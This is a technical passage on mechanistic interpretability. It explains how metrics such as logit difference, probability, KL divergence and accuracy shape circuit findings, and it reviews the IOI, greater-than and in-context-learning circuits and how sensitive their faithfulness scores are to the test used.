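The probability of the right answer does reflect competition from "the", but the effect of a given logit change depends on the starting probability. Adding 2 to a token's logit, with the others unchanged, multiplies its odds by e², or about 7.4. This raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.88, but raises 0.001 only to 0.007 and 0.99 only to 0.999. A component that adds the same amount to the right answer's logit on every prompt therefore looks important on some prompts and negligible on others.

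In 2023, Zhang and Nanda showed that using probability as the metric can hide whole components. The IOI circuit includes two heads, 10.7 and 11.10, that push against the correct name. When the researchers patched clean outputs into prompts with the two people's roles swapped, they detected both heads using logit difference or KL divergence, but only one using probability. The original answer had an average probability of just 0.03 on the corrupted prompts, so patching could lower that average by at most 0.03. Their threshold for detecting a negative head was an effect of about −0.027, close to the largest possible drop, so they missed head 11.10, whose effect was −0.022.

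They then worsened the problem by corrupting the prompts with three unrelated names. The original answer's probability fell to 0.0005, and the probability metric now missed both heads, while the logit difference still detected them. Under Gaussian noise, the starting probability was 0.13, high enough for the probability metric to detect both heads.

The choice of score also changed where a behaviour seemed to take place. In GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda restored groups of five MLP layers on factual prompts, at one token position at a time. They compared the effect at the last token of the subject (the thing the fact is about) with that at the subject's middle tokens. The effect at the last token was 4.3 times as large when measured by probability, but only 1.2 times as large when measured by logit difference. The evidence for an influential earlier claim, that models retrieve facts at the last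 subject token, therefore looks stronger when measured by probability.

Log probability has no floor at zero. For an unlikely answer, it rises almost one for one with the answer's logit. For example, adding 2 to the logit of "Mary" in the second row of the table raises its log probability by 1.96. When the answer's probability is already close to 1, log probability barely rises, and the same addition in the first row raises it by only 0.05. We also can't tell from a rise in log probability whether the model has become better at choosing between the names or just gives names in general more probability.

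KL divergence compares the full output distributions. If P is the clean run's distribution and Q the altered one, it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σₜ pₜ log(pₜ / qₜ)

Weilun Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, gives a formula that relates it to the logit difference. If δₜ is the change in token t's logit, then for small changes

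KL ≈ ½ Σ pₜ pᵤ (δₜ − δᵤ)²

with the sum running over every pair of tokens t and u. Each bracket is the change in one logit difference. KL divergence thus combines the changes in all possible logit differences and gives most weight to pairs in which both tokens are likely.

In the TransformerLens IOI example about the bottle of milk, "Mary" had a probability of 70%, while "John" and "the" had between 4% and 5% each. KL divergence gives the Mary–"the" pair a weight of 0.033 and the Mary–John pair a weight of 0.032. The usual logit difference counts only the Mary–John pair.

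Because the formula squares each change, KL divergence does not show whether a change helped or hurt. It also counts changes unrelated to the task. In the table, lowering "John" slightly increases the KL divergence from the model's starting distribution, from 4.89 to 4.98, even though the logit difference improves by 2.

KL scores are also prone to numerical error, because most edges barely affect the output and their scores are so small that rounding can distort them. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) tests the calculation in PyTorch, a standard neural network library. For IOI in GPT-2 small at ordinary 32-bit precision, 19.3% of the edge scores were either negative, which is mathematically impossible, or off by more than 10%. The ranking of edges barely changed, so a method that uses only the ranking would find the same circuit. At one common 16-bit precision,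 81.4% of the scores were wrong and their rank correlation with the true scores fell to 0.74.

KL divergence can also become infinite when a computer rounds a very small probability to exactly zero, because the formula then divides by zero. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports this problem for Pythia-160M, a small model, so its main results use differences in logits or probabilities. The KL experiments that did run led to the same general conclusions.

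Top-1 accuracy, the share of prompts on which the right answer outranks every other token, is closest to what a user would notice. It reflects the change in the table when "the" becomes the top token. But it changes only when the right answer gains or loses first place, so it stays the same when the probability of "Mary" later rises sevenfold.

### A smaller margin and the same answer

Accuracy and logit difference can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the same heads. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Yongzhong Xu, June 2026) reports an example from OLMoE, a model that uses about one billion of its seven billion parameters at a time. On 500 IOI prompts, Xu replaced the outputs of five heads that attend strongly to the giver's name with their averages. The logit difference fell from 3.95 to 0.95, but top-1 accuracy barely changed from 58.6%.

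Ablating five other heads, which attend to the recipient as name movers do, lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points, compared with an average of 0.5 for random sets of heads in the same layers. Someone who measured only accuracy would keep these heads and discard the first five, which account for about three quarters of the margin between the names.

The low starting accuracy helps to explain the result. OLMoE ranked the recipient above the giver on 99.6% of prompts, but on about 41% of prompts it ranked some token that was not a name above both. On those prompts, a smaller gap between the names could not lower accuracy, because the model was already giving another answer. On most of the rest, the recipient presumably stayed ahead by a smaller margin.

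Competition from other tokens can't be the whole explanation, though, because Yongzhong Xu found the same pattern in OLMo, a related model with one billion parameters that completes the greater-than sentences correctly 99.6% of the time. The gap between valid and invalid years was about 5 logits. Ablating five heads that attend to the starting year lowered that gap by 1.98 logits but lowered accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points.

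Such heads belong in the circuit if the behaviour to be explained is how strongly the model prefers its answer, but not if it is only which answer the model gives on these prompts. A model with a smaller margin might fail on harder prompts.

The averages also hide variation between prompts. In Pythia 1B, ablating both groups of heads together lowered the average logit difference from 4.00 to −0.47, so the model preferred the giver's name on average, but it still gave the right name on 37.6% of prompts.

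These experiments are worth repeating because the same paper reports that GPT-2 small ranks the recipient above the giver on only 57% of prompts, whereas Wang and colleagues measured 99.3%. The paper's IOI prompts all follow a single sentence frame, but a change of wording seems unlikely to explain so large a gap. The findings about OLMoE and OLMo do not depend on the GPT-2 figure, but they come from the same evaluation method.

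### Answers that are sets of tokens

Many tasks have no single right answer. A sentence may call for any valid year, any plural verb or any word for a person. The researcher then has to compare a set of right tokens A with a set of wrong ones B, and there are at least three ways to do it:

- **Average the logits:** the mean logit in A minus the mean logit in B.
- **Sum the probabilities:** the total probability of A minus the total probability of B.
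- **Take logs of the sums:** the log of A's total probability minus the log of B's.

When each set has one token, the first and last of these equal the ordinary logit difference. With larger sets, they can rank the two sets in opposite orders. Suppose A has two tokens with logits 10 and 0, and B has two with logits 6 and 6. The table gives the scores when these are the only four tokens, and after adding an unrelated fifth token with a logit of 15.

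| Score | Four tokens | With the fifth token |
|---|---|---|
| Average of logits | −1 | −1 |
| Sum of probabilities | 0.93 | 0.006 |
| Log of summed probabilities | 3.31 | 3.31 |

Averaging the logits favours B because the very unlikely token in A counts as much as the likely one. The other two scores favour A, which holds about 96% of the probability when there are only four tokens. Adding the fifth token reduces the difference in summed probabilities to almost zero. The averaged-logit score and the remaining score don't change, so they are as insensitive to tokens outside A and B as the ordinary logit difference is to outside competitors.

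According to *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, researchers conventionally use the logit difference when each answer is a single token and a difference in probability otherwise. Punzo and colleagues departed from this convention in July 2026. Their prompts come in pairs such as "The victim was examined by the", which calls for a person, and "The victim was blinded by the", which calls for an inanimate cause. For GPT-2 small, each answer set contains 450 nouns.

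They compared three scores: the average logit difference over all the nouns, the same average over only the highest-scoring nouns in each set, and the difference in average probability. They included the second in case hundreds of irrelevant nouns diluted the signal. They chose the first because it covers the whole contrast between the sets, behaved consistently across models, and avoided the problem of probabilities bunching near zero.

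Averaging over many nouns can hide a large change in one of them. After "The ship was maneuvered by the", "captain" is a more plausible next word than "lawyer". Raising the logit of "captain" by 4.5 can make it up to 90 times as likely, but it moves an average over 450 nouns by only 0.01. The score therefore reflects a general lean towards words for people more than the particular word the model would produce. That suits the study's aim of examining animacy as a category, but it is weaker evidence about how the model completes any given sentence.

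The score also determined which prompts they studied. They kept a pair only if the average favoured people on the first prompt and things on the second, which left 4,721 of 9,532 pairs for GPT-2 small. A different score would have selected different pairs and might have led to a different circuit.

Summing the probabilities of several tokens and then taking the log gives unlikely tokens little weight and keeps small values from bunching together. Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, uses this method to score moral judgments, with "Acceptable", "Yes" and their lower-case forms on one side and "Unacceptable", "No" and their lower-case forms on the other. "Acceptable" had a probability below 0.1 on 59% of Shi's test examples, so shifts in raw probability would have been hard to see. Shi calls the result a logit difference, although it is not a difference between two logits or between two averages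 of logits. Readers who compare "logit differences" from different papers need to check which formula each paper uses.

A related approach compares one right answer with several rivals. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, study why models miscount the letters in a word. They subtract the average logit of the two most likely wrong tokens from the logit of the right count. In the three-token example above, this score would fall from 4 to −1 when "the" became the most likely token, because "the" would be one of the rivals.

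Datta and colleagues report a second score alongside the logit difference: the probability of the model's actual answer minus the probability of the right one. They use logits to find which components raise or lower support for the right count, because each component's contribution adds to the total. They use probabilities to measure how far the right count trails the model's answer in the final output. For patching they use only logits, because the probability of a token no longer among the leading candidates is too small to give a stable measure of recovery.

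### Two error rates for GPT-2 small

Two very different figures for the same model show how much the unmeasured tokens matter for IOI. The 99.3% that Wang and colleagues measured implies an error rate of about 1%, while *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7%, an error rate of about 20%.

Wang and colleagues compared the logits of two names, so the model failed only when the giver's name had a higher logit than the recipient's. Moghadasi and Ghaderi instead had the model continue each of 300 sentences by choosing its most likely token at every step, and counted a success only if the first word was the recipient's name. Grammatical continuations that began with words like "the" or "his" therefore counted as failures.

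The earlier data were already consistent with such failures. Wang and colleagues also reported that the model gave the recipient's name an average probability of only 49%. At their average logit difference of 3.56, the recipient's name gets about 97% of the probability that goes to the two names. Roughly half of the model's probability must therefore go to other tokens, which the logit difference doesn't measure.

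The prompts also differed, which explains much of the gap. Of the 61 failures, 42 came from the 45 sentences in which someone gives away "the keys". The other 255 sentences failed 7.5% of the time. In four more random samples of prompts, overall accuracy reached as high as 85.7%, but sentences about keys failed at least 75% of the time in every sample.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi do not list the wrong outputs, so we can't tell how many of them were the giver's name. An obvious continuation of "The keys to" is "the", as in "the keys to the house". If the model produced "the", it may still have given the right name a higher logit than the wrong one on nearly all of these prompts too. The logit difference would then count those prompts as successes even though the model didn't output a name.

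## Circuits traced by hand

Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small by working backwards from the logits. At each step they used path patching to find the heads that feed the ones they already had, and then ran other experiments to work out what the new heads do. The finished circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven groups, listed here in the order of discovery:

| Group | Heads | Where they attend | What they do |
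|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | from the last word to the recipient | copy the recipient's name to the output |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | from the last word to the recipient | lower the score of the name they attend to |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | from the last word to the giver's second mention | steer the name movers away from the giver |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | from the giver's second mention to the first | signal that a name occurs twice, and where |
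| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | from the giver's second mention to the word after the first | send the same signal by another route |
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | from the word after the giver's first mention back to that mention | mark that word so that induction heads can find it |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | varies | take over when the name movers are missing |

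(The "S" stands for the subject of the second clause, who is the giver.)

### IOI: from the output back to the names

The researchers began by patching each head's path from the last position to the logits, using the head's output on an ABC prompt. They let the MLPs recompute, so a path they call "direct" can run through an MLP. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 sharply lowered the logit difference, while patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised it.

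The three helpful heads give an average of 0.59 of their attention to the recipient's name. Attention alone doesn't show what a head does with the information, so Wang and colleagues also examined what the heads write. Across 500 prompts, the more a head attended to a name, the more it wrote in the direction that raises that name's logit (correlation above 0.81). They also simulated what a head would write if it attended only to one name. They took the residual stream at the name's position after the first MLP and multiplied it by the head's fixed matrix, then by the unembedding matrix. For the name movers, the original name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

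The two harmful heads also attend to names, but they lower the logits of the names they attend to. With the sign of the head's matrix reversed, they pass the same copying test 98% of the time, against 12% for an average head. Wang and colleagues guess, but did not test, that these heads make the model's predictions less confident, which would help because training penalises confident mistakes heavily.

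The researchers next looked into why the name movers attend to Mary and not to John. A head's attention depends on its queries and keys. The keys at Mary's position come before anything in the sentence has marked her as the recipient, so the researchers looked at the queries, which the name movers compute at the last word. By path patching from every earlier head into those queries, they found four S-inhibition heads. When they patched all four at once, the name movers attended more to the first mention of the giver and less to the recipient.

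These four heads could be signalling either "avoid John" or "avoid the name in that position". To distinguish the two, Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from sentences that changed the repeated name, the position of its first mention, or both. The table gives the resulting logit difference.

| Repeated name in the other sentence | First mention in the same place | First mention in the other name's place |
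|---|---|---|
| the giver's | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| an unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| the recipient's | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A simple sum fits all six results with an average error of 7% of the original score:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × place + 0.99 × name

Here "place" is 1 or −1, and "name" is 1, 0 or −1 for the three rows. Place therefore matters more than twice as much as name. The three-step algorithm in which the model discards any repeated name fairly describes the result, but the heads carry it out mostly with a pointer to a position. The pointer seems to be relative, because adding words before the sentence barely changed the logit difference (3.56 before, 3.57 after).

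The S-inhibition heads read from the giver's second mention, so something must already have written the pointer there. Path patching into the S-inhibition heads' values identified four heads. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend from the second "John" to the first, while 5.5 and 6.9 attend from the second "John" to the word after the first, as induction heads typically do. Path patching into the keys of 5.5 and 6.9 then identified the previous-token heads they depend on, 2.2 and 4.11.

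To check these roles outside IOI, the researchers ran the model on 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 tokens. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the three that attended most to a token's earlier copy, 5.5 and 6.9 were among the top five for induction, and 2.2 and 4.11 attended most to the previous token. The evidence for 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 is weaker because they affect the S-inhibition heads mainly through their keys, their attention is diffuse, and 0.10 did not behave like a duplicate-token head on random text.

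A last experiment linked the duplicate-token and induction heads to the pointer. Replacing their outputs with those from sentences where the name was first mentioned in a different place lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Changing the name but not its place had less than 8% of that effect. How induction heads supply a position is unexplained, since in other tasks they help predict the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence.

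The backup name movers are the heads that took over when Wang and colleagues removed the three name movers. The researchers call their cut-off for including these heads arbitrary, and only four of the eight behave much like name movers. Head 9.7, one of the other four, attends to the giver's second mention and writes negatively.

The circuit contains no MLPs because the researchers left all twelve running throughout. Removing the first MLP reverses the sign of the logit difference. Removing any one of the other eleven has little effect, but removing all eleven together brings the logit difference to −1.1. The 26 heads therefore need the MLPs to do the task, and nobody had explained the MLPs' role.

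### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for a finished circuit. Let F(C) be the average logit difference when every head outside circuit C has its average output over ABC prompts, and let M be the whole model. Faithfulness concerns the gap

|F(M) − F(C)|

which should be small. For the 26 heads it is 0.46, or 13% of the model's 3.56, and this is the source of the often-quoted figure that the circuit recovers 87% of the logit difference. The number depends on the method: Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, scored the same heads at 96% with mean ablation and 64% with resampling.

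A circuit can pass this test while missing a backup that the model also uses. Completeness therefore requires the circuit and the model to respond alike to damage. For every set K of heads in the circuit,

|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

should be small, where "\ K" means that the heads in K are removed as well. If C is only one of two identical parallel circuits, the gap is large when K is the whole of C, because the model still works without it.

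The 26 heads form about 67 million possible sets K. Wang and colleagues tried random sets and whole groups and found only small gaps. They then built sets one head at a time, choosing heads that made the gap large, and reached a gap of 3.09, nearly the model's entire logit difference. One such set combined two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. Because these sets mixed heads from different groups, they gave little hint of what the circuit lacks.

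Minimality guards against padding. For each head v in the circuit, there should be some set K of other heads for which

|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|

is large, meaning that v matters once K is gone. With the other three S-inhibition heads removed, for instance, removing 8.10 lowers the logit difference from 1.01 to 0.24. Every head had an effect of at least 1% of the full logit difference.

This standard is lenient. Researchers may choose K separately for each head, and the backups 9.0 and 11.9 pass by moving the score from 0.45 to 0.41. The formula also ignores the direction of the change, so head 9.6 passes as a name mover even though removing it, after the other two, raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11.

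A comparison with a simpler circuit shows how little faithfulness alone can establish. Wang and colleagues built this circuit from 13 heads, leaving out the negative and backup name movers and the three diffuse heads. Its reported faithfulness gap, 0.1, is no larger than the full circuit's. Tests that removed random sets or whole groups of heads showed that the smaller circuit was incomplete, but did not show this for the full one. Under the harsher search, both circuits did about equally badly.

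The circuit led to a successful prediction. If the model relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating the recipient's name too should cause more errors. Inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" cut the logit difference from 3.55 to 1.23, and the share of prompts on which the model ranked the giver above the recipient rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. Inserting a sentence about the giver had no such effect. But the model still ranked the recipient higher on more than three quarters of the altered prompts, even though the three-step algorithm leaves no name to output when both are repeated. Something else must distinguish the names in these cases, which the authors say they don't fully understand.

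### Greater-than: a circuit that needs MLPs

IOI mostly requires moving information between positions, which only attention heads can do. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) studies a task in which the model must also compute something. The prompts follow the template "The [noun] lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", with 120 nouns such as "war" and "pilgrimage", and the model should complete the second year so that it is later than the first. The dataset excludes years that are a single token in GPT-2's vocabulary, such as 1700, because the model would not normally produce them in two pieces.

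Because a start year of 1741 has 58 valid endings, comparing one valid year with one invalid year would ignore nearly all of the behaviour. If YY is the two-digit start year and p(y) the probability of ending y, the score is instead

Σ p(y) for y > YY, minus Σ p(y) for y ≤ YY

which runs from −1 to 1 and, unlike a logit difference, reflects competition from words that are not years. GPT-2 small averages 81.7%, so invalid years can have at most about 9% of its probability.

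A model that always answered 99 would get a perfect score without using the start year. Hanna and colleagues therefore added a second measure, the probability of the year just after the start year minus that of the year just before it. This difference averages 6.0%, so probability rises sharply at the start year.

The researchers made corrupted prompts by changing the start year to 01. A component that reads 01 instead of 41 will support years like 1720, which are wrong for a start year of 41. Path patching to the logits showed that MLPs 8, 9, 10 and 11 and head 9.1 have the largest direct effects. An MLP works at one position and has no direct access to the start year at an earlier one, so the researchers looked for heads that feed these MLPs. They found six more heads: 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8 and 8.11. Two of them, 5.5 and 6.9, are also induction heads in the IOI circuit.

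The heads attend from the end of the prompt to the start year. Multiplying their outputs by the unembedding matrix shows that they raise the start year above every other token, even though the start year is not a valid answer. They apparently bring the number 41 to the final position, where the MLPs can use it.

The same calculation shows that MLPs 9 and 10 raise only the years after the start year. MLP 11 raises roughly the next fifty years, which would fit a limit on how long an event can last. MLP 8 does not show this pattern and works mainly through the later MLPs. Corrupting its direct path to the logits lowers the score by 14%, while corrupting its paths through other MLPs lowers it by 39%. For MLP 10, the same two corruptions lower the score by 56% and 16%.

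No single neuron in an MLP can do the comparison. Each neuron adds a fixed vector multiplied by its activation, so it favours the same years in every prompt, more or less strongly. The correct years, however, depend on the start year. Several neurons together can do it. For example, one might favour all years after 40 and fire when the start year is at least 40, and another might do the same for 60. If the start year is 65, both fire and the years after 60 get the most support. If it is 45, only the first fires. Hanna and colleagues found that summing the ten most important of MLP 10's 3,072 neurons gives a rough greater-than comparison, and summing 100 or 200 gives a sharper one.

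They tested the circuit by feeding the 01 prompts into everything outside it. The score was 72.7%, about 89% of the full model's. Corrupting only the circuit gave −36.6%, so the circuit is necessary as well as largely sufficient. A longer version that starts from the input tokens, adding MLPs 0 to 3 and three first-layer heads, scored 71.5%.

The researchers also tested the circuit on other wording, which Wang and colleagues had done only to a limited extent. It recovered 98.8% of performance on sentences where something "started" in one year and "ended" in another, and 88.9% on price ranges. On a rising list of years it recovered 67.8%, or 90.3% after they added MLP 7 and two heads.

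GPT-2 small also uses this circuit where it shouldn't, predicting a later year even when the sentence gives the end year first and asks for the start year. Given "17YY is smaller than 17", the model repeats YY and uses entirely different heads and MLPs. The circuit therefore seems to predict a later number in certain kinds of text rather than compare numbers in general.

It is unclear whether the model calculates its answers or looks up memorised ones. It represents the start years in numerical order along a curve, which would suit a calculation, but deleting the dimensions that contain this curve hardly affected performance.

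*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, studies the same task with a newer tool, the cross-layer transcoder. This is a separate network trained to imitate the model's MLPs. It reads the input to each MLP and predicts the output of that MLP and all later ones, using many features, only a few of which are active at once. Goodfire trained a transcoder with 589,824 features on GPT-2 small, identified the most influential features for a prompt about a war that began in 1711, and then varied the start year.

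Several features favour later years, but less neatly than the neurons in the original study. The strongest feature for the answer "18" favours years above 60 almost regardless of the start year. Another is active only for start years from 6 to 14, and a third only for 11. One feature favours even years after an odd start year, and outside this task it responds within paired opposites, for example to the "and" in "pros and cons".

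The narrow features look more like entries in a lookup table than parts of a general comparison, but they were selected by their effect on one prompt about 1711, so some are likely to be specific to 11. The researchers acknowledge that averaging over many prompts might give cleaner results. The transcoder also only approximates the MLPs. It supports the finding that the MLPs promote later years but does not establish how they do so.

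### In-context learning: 189 heads

In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) applied the same style of analysis to models about thirty times the size of GPT-2 small. Each prompt contains up to a dozen sentences with arbitrary labels, such as "foo" after every compliment and "bar" after every complaint, followed by a new sentence for the model to label. They score the model by the margin, which is the log probability of the right label minus that of the other. For one-token labels, the margin equals the logit difference.

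In the proposed mechanism, each label in the prompt works like an entry in a table. The label token's key holds the class of the sentence before it (compliment or complaint), and its value holds the label itself. Reader heads at the end of the prompt find entries whose class matches that of the new sentence and copy their labels.

Patching keys and values separately supports this. In Qwen3-4B, swapping "foo" and "bar" throughout the prompt moves the margin by −7.18. Patching only the values that the eight most selective readers use at the label tokens moves it by −2.16, while patching only the keys moves it by +0.56, in the opposite direction. When one example sentence changes class but keeps its label, the pattern reverses, with the keys moving the margin by −0.55 and the values by +0.10.

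Some steps depend on a few heads. For example, heads 22.10 and 23.26 together account for 40% of the effect of changing the new sentence's class. The reading step, however, is spread over about ninety heads. Removing twenty of them lowers the margin by 0.74, while removing twenty random heads from the same layers barely changes it. Removing any one reading head lowers the margin by at most 0.09. There are also 24 "brake" heads that push against the most recent label, much like the negative name movers in IOI. Removing them raises the margin by 1.39.

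Gao and Gao then tested faithfulness by keeping only the heads they had named and the late MLPs, and replacing the outputs of all other heads at the final position. The table gives the margin for two pairs of labels. The matched replacements come from another prompt with the same labels.

| Heads kept | Replacement for the others | "foo"/"bar" | "quil"/"zorp" |
|---|---|---|---|
| all 1,152 | none | 0.55 | 1.14 |
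| 67 named | average over ordinary text | −0.88 | −0.79 |
| random set of the same size | average over ordinary text | −0.79 | −0.83 |
| none | average over ordinary text | −0.81 | −0.82 |
| 79 named | matched prompt | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| random set of about the same size | matched prompt | −0.10 | 0.16 |
| 189 named | matched prompt | 1.44 | 2.40 |
| random set of the same size | matched prompt | −0.09 | 0.16 |

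In the first version of the test, the named heads did no better than random heads or no heads at all. Gao and Gao attribute this to the replacement values, which were averages over ordinary text. These averages are so unlike the heads' outputs on these prompts that replacing a thousand outputs put the model in a state its late layers had never processed, and no set of heads could have restored its performance.

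With matched prompts and twelve more heads, the circuit clearly beat random sets. The authors say it keeps about 60% of the margin, with individual results ranging from 49% to 77% depending on the labels and on whether the replacement is a single matched prompt or an average. An early version of the matched test mistakenly took replacements from the same sentences with different labels. Correcting this changed one result for the 79 heads from 0.49 above the intact model to 0.28 below it.

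The final circuit adds 110 heads that Gao and Gao found while studying labels with meanings of their own, such as "animal" and "food". Its margin is more than double the full model's, because many of the heads it still leaves out reduce the margin. Gao and Gao treat this as evidence that the circuit is complete in the layers that matter. However, it matches the full model less closely than the 79 heads do under Wang and colleagues' faithfulness formula. The gap from the full model grows from 0.28 to 0.89 for one pair of labels and from 0.47 to 1.26 for the other. The 189 heads are enough to do the task, but they don't reproduce how strongly the model prefers its answer.

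The test is also narrower than the one for IOI. Every head still runs normally at all earlier positions, including the label tokens where the model builds its table, so the result applies only to how the model reads the table.

### Small circuits in larger models

The 189 heads make up 16% of Qwen3-4B's heads, a slightly smaller share than the IOI circuit's 18% of GPT-2 small's. But a researcher can examine the IOI circuit's 26 heads one by one. Gao and Gao describe most of their 189 as populations. They test what each population does together and don't claim that any one member is necessary.

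They argue that some steps need many heads because each head's output is limited. No head in Qwen3-4B directly adds more than 0.2 to the margin, so a margin of 1.3 requires at least seven. But their own experiment shows that this can't be the whole reason. Removing seventeen of the twenty main readers lowered the margin on one pair of labels by 0.89, and quadrupling the output of the other three reduced that loss only to 0.46, so the seventeen must contribute something besides the size of their output.

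Model size alone has a modest effect. Across four Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, the share of the margin that depends on the most important reader falls from 22% to 15%.

The model family may matter too. In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) gave six models questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?" and patched one head at a time. In Qwen2.5-3B, two heads restored 37% and 20% of the logit difference, and the next best restored only 7%. In Gemma 2 9B, no head restored more than 8%. Bhardia and colleagues conclude that Qwen models concentrate the comparison in a few heads, while Llama and Gemma spread it out.

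Their patching results support this for Gemma but not for Llama. The best head in Llama 3 8B restored 23% and the next 9%, a more concentrated effect than in Qwen2.5-7B, where the top two heads restored 22% and 13%. The evidence for Llama is instead that its activity already separates true from false comparisons two layers before the best head. That head may be passing on an answer computed earlier, in which case a small set of high-scoring heads would be only the last part of a larger circuit.

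## Faithfulness scores and their dependence on the test

Researchers usually sum up a circuit in one faithfulness score, such as the 87% that Wang and colleagues reported for the IOI circuit. But the same circuit can get a very different score when details of the test change.

### Two formulas

Let m(M) be the full model's average logit difference, and m(C) the average when only circuit C is left intact. The simpler formula, logit difference recovered, is

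m(C) / m(M) × 100

If the model averages 4 and the circuit 3, the circuit recovers 75%.

A model with nothing left intact does not necessarily score zero, however. Suppose the replacement values come from prompts in which the two people swap roles. With every component ablated, the model behaves exactly as it would on those prompts and prefers the other name, perhaps by 4 logits. Many researchers therefore subtract the score of this "empty circuit", written ∅, much as in the formula for a single patch:

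faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Hanna and colleagues use this version, with the corrupted run as the baseline. The choice matters, as the same circuit shows with three made-up baselines:

| Logit difference of the empty circuit | Logit difference recovered | Score with the baseline subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 50% |
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| −4 | 75% | 87.5% |

Either score can fall outside the range 0 to 100%. Logit difference recovered is negative when the circuit gives the higher logit to the wrong answer and the full model gives it to the right one. With the baseline subtracted, a negative score means the circuit does worse than the empty circuit, though it may still give the higher logit to the right answer. In GPT-2 small, for example, Rai and colleagues found that a circuit for continuing repeated sequences scored −47% on IOI.

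A score above 100% means the circuit favors the right answer more strongly than the full model does. Zhang and colleagues measured 149% on IOI for circuits from Edge Pruning, a method that learns which edges to keep. A circuit can score this high when it leaves out components that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers. Hanna and colleagues point out that choosing only the edges that help most would produce a better-performing circuit but discard important components that lower performance. They therefore rank edges by the absolute size of their effect.

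Whether a faithfulness score of 149% is better than 100% depends on what the circuit is for, so *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses two measures. For each method, it plots faithfulness against circuit size at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. The area under the curve is larger when the circuits perform the task well. The area between the curve and the 100% line measures how far the circuits' performance is from the model's, so a circuit at 150% scores as badly as one at 50%.

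### Six choices behind a score

The formula is only part of the test. Miller and colleagues identified six choices that a researcher makes when ablating a model to test a circuit:

| Choice | Common options |
|---|---|
| Size of the units | layers; heads and MLPs; neurons; learned features |
| What to alter | nodes, edges, or whole paths from input to output |
| Replacement value | zero, noise, an average, or the value from another prompt |
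| Token positions | all of them, or only those the circuit specifies |
| Direction | corrupt a clean run, or restore clean values in a corrupted run |
| What to ablate or restore | the circuit, or everything else |

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices. The studies also used different metrics.

The last two choices together give four tests. If a researcher ablates the circuit in a clean run, performance should collapse. If they restore everything except the circuit in a corrupted run, the model should still fail. The other two tests measure how well the circuit reproduces the model. One ablates everything outside the circuit in a clean run, and the other restores the circuit in a corrupted run. Miller and colleagues warn that these two are not equivalent. In the second, components outside the circuit can receive the restored values and pass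 them on, so information from the clean prompt can travel along edges that the circuit leaves out.

### The IOI circuit retested

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections between heads at particular token positions, but they tested it by ablating whole heads. For the replacement values, they averaged each head's output over about seven ABC prompts per template. Miller and colleagues repeated the test with 100 ABC prompts and varied three of the choices:

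| Change to the test | Effect on logit difference recovered |
|---|---|
| ablate edges instead of nodes | substantially higher |
| use values from single ABC prompts instead of averages | lower, but the difference was statistically significant only for nodes |
| ablate at every token position instead of only those specified | lower |

Scores ranged from below 0% to above 100%, depending on the combination. Miller and colleagues think some of these results would have made Wang and colleagues much less confident in the circuit, and might have led them to include different edges.

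The test closest to the original hypothesis ablates edges at the specified positions. Its median score was well over 100%, so the circuit as described favors the right name more strongly than the full model does. The node test keeps all of a chosen head's outgoing connections, including ones the circuit does not list. Those extra connections must on balance lower the logit difference, which brings the score down to a more convincing 87%.

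The score also rose steadily with the number of ABC prompts in the average. An average over one prompt is the same as a resampled value, so this result and the lower scores from resampling may have the same cause. An average over a few prompts still carries information about the specific names in them, which may push the model towards a wrong answer.

Prompts with the names in BABA order ("When John and Mary went to the store, John gave...") also scored consistently higher than those in ABBA order. The 87% is therefore an average over two groups of prompts on which the circuit reproduces the model's behavior to different degrees, although the proposed algorithm treats them alike.

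### Other circuits and other replacement values

Miller and colleagues found similar problems in two more circuits. One is the "docstring" circuit, which predicts the next argument's name in a Python function's documentation in a small attention-only model. This circuit did much better when they ablated edges with averages than with resampled values. Restricting it to its specified token positions lowered its score sharply, which suggests that the model also performs important computation at other positions.

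The other circuit recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. When every component was replaced by its average, the model was right about a third of the time, the same as random guessing. When the values were instead resampled from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, the model was never right, and neither was the circuit. Averaging removes information about the athlete, while resampling adds information that points to a wrong sport. Miller and colleagues note that this does not refute the original study, which aimed to locate where the model recalls the fact, not to find a complete circuit.

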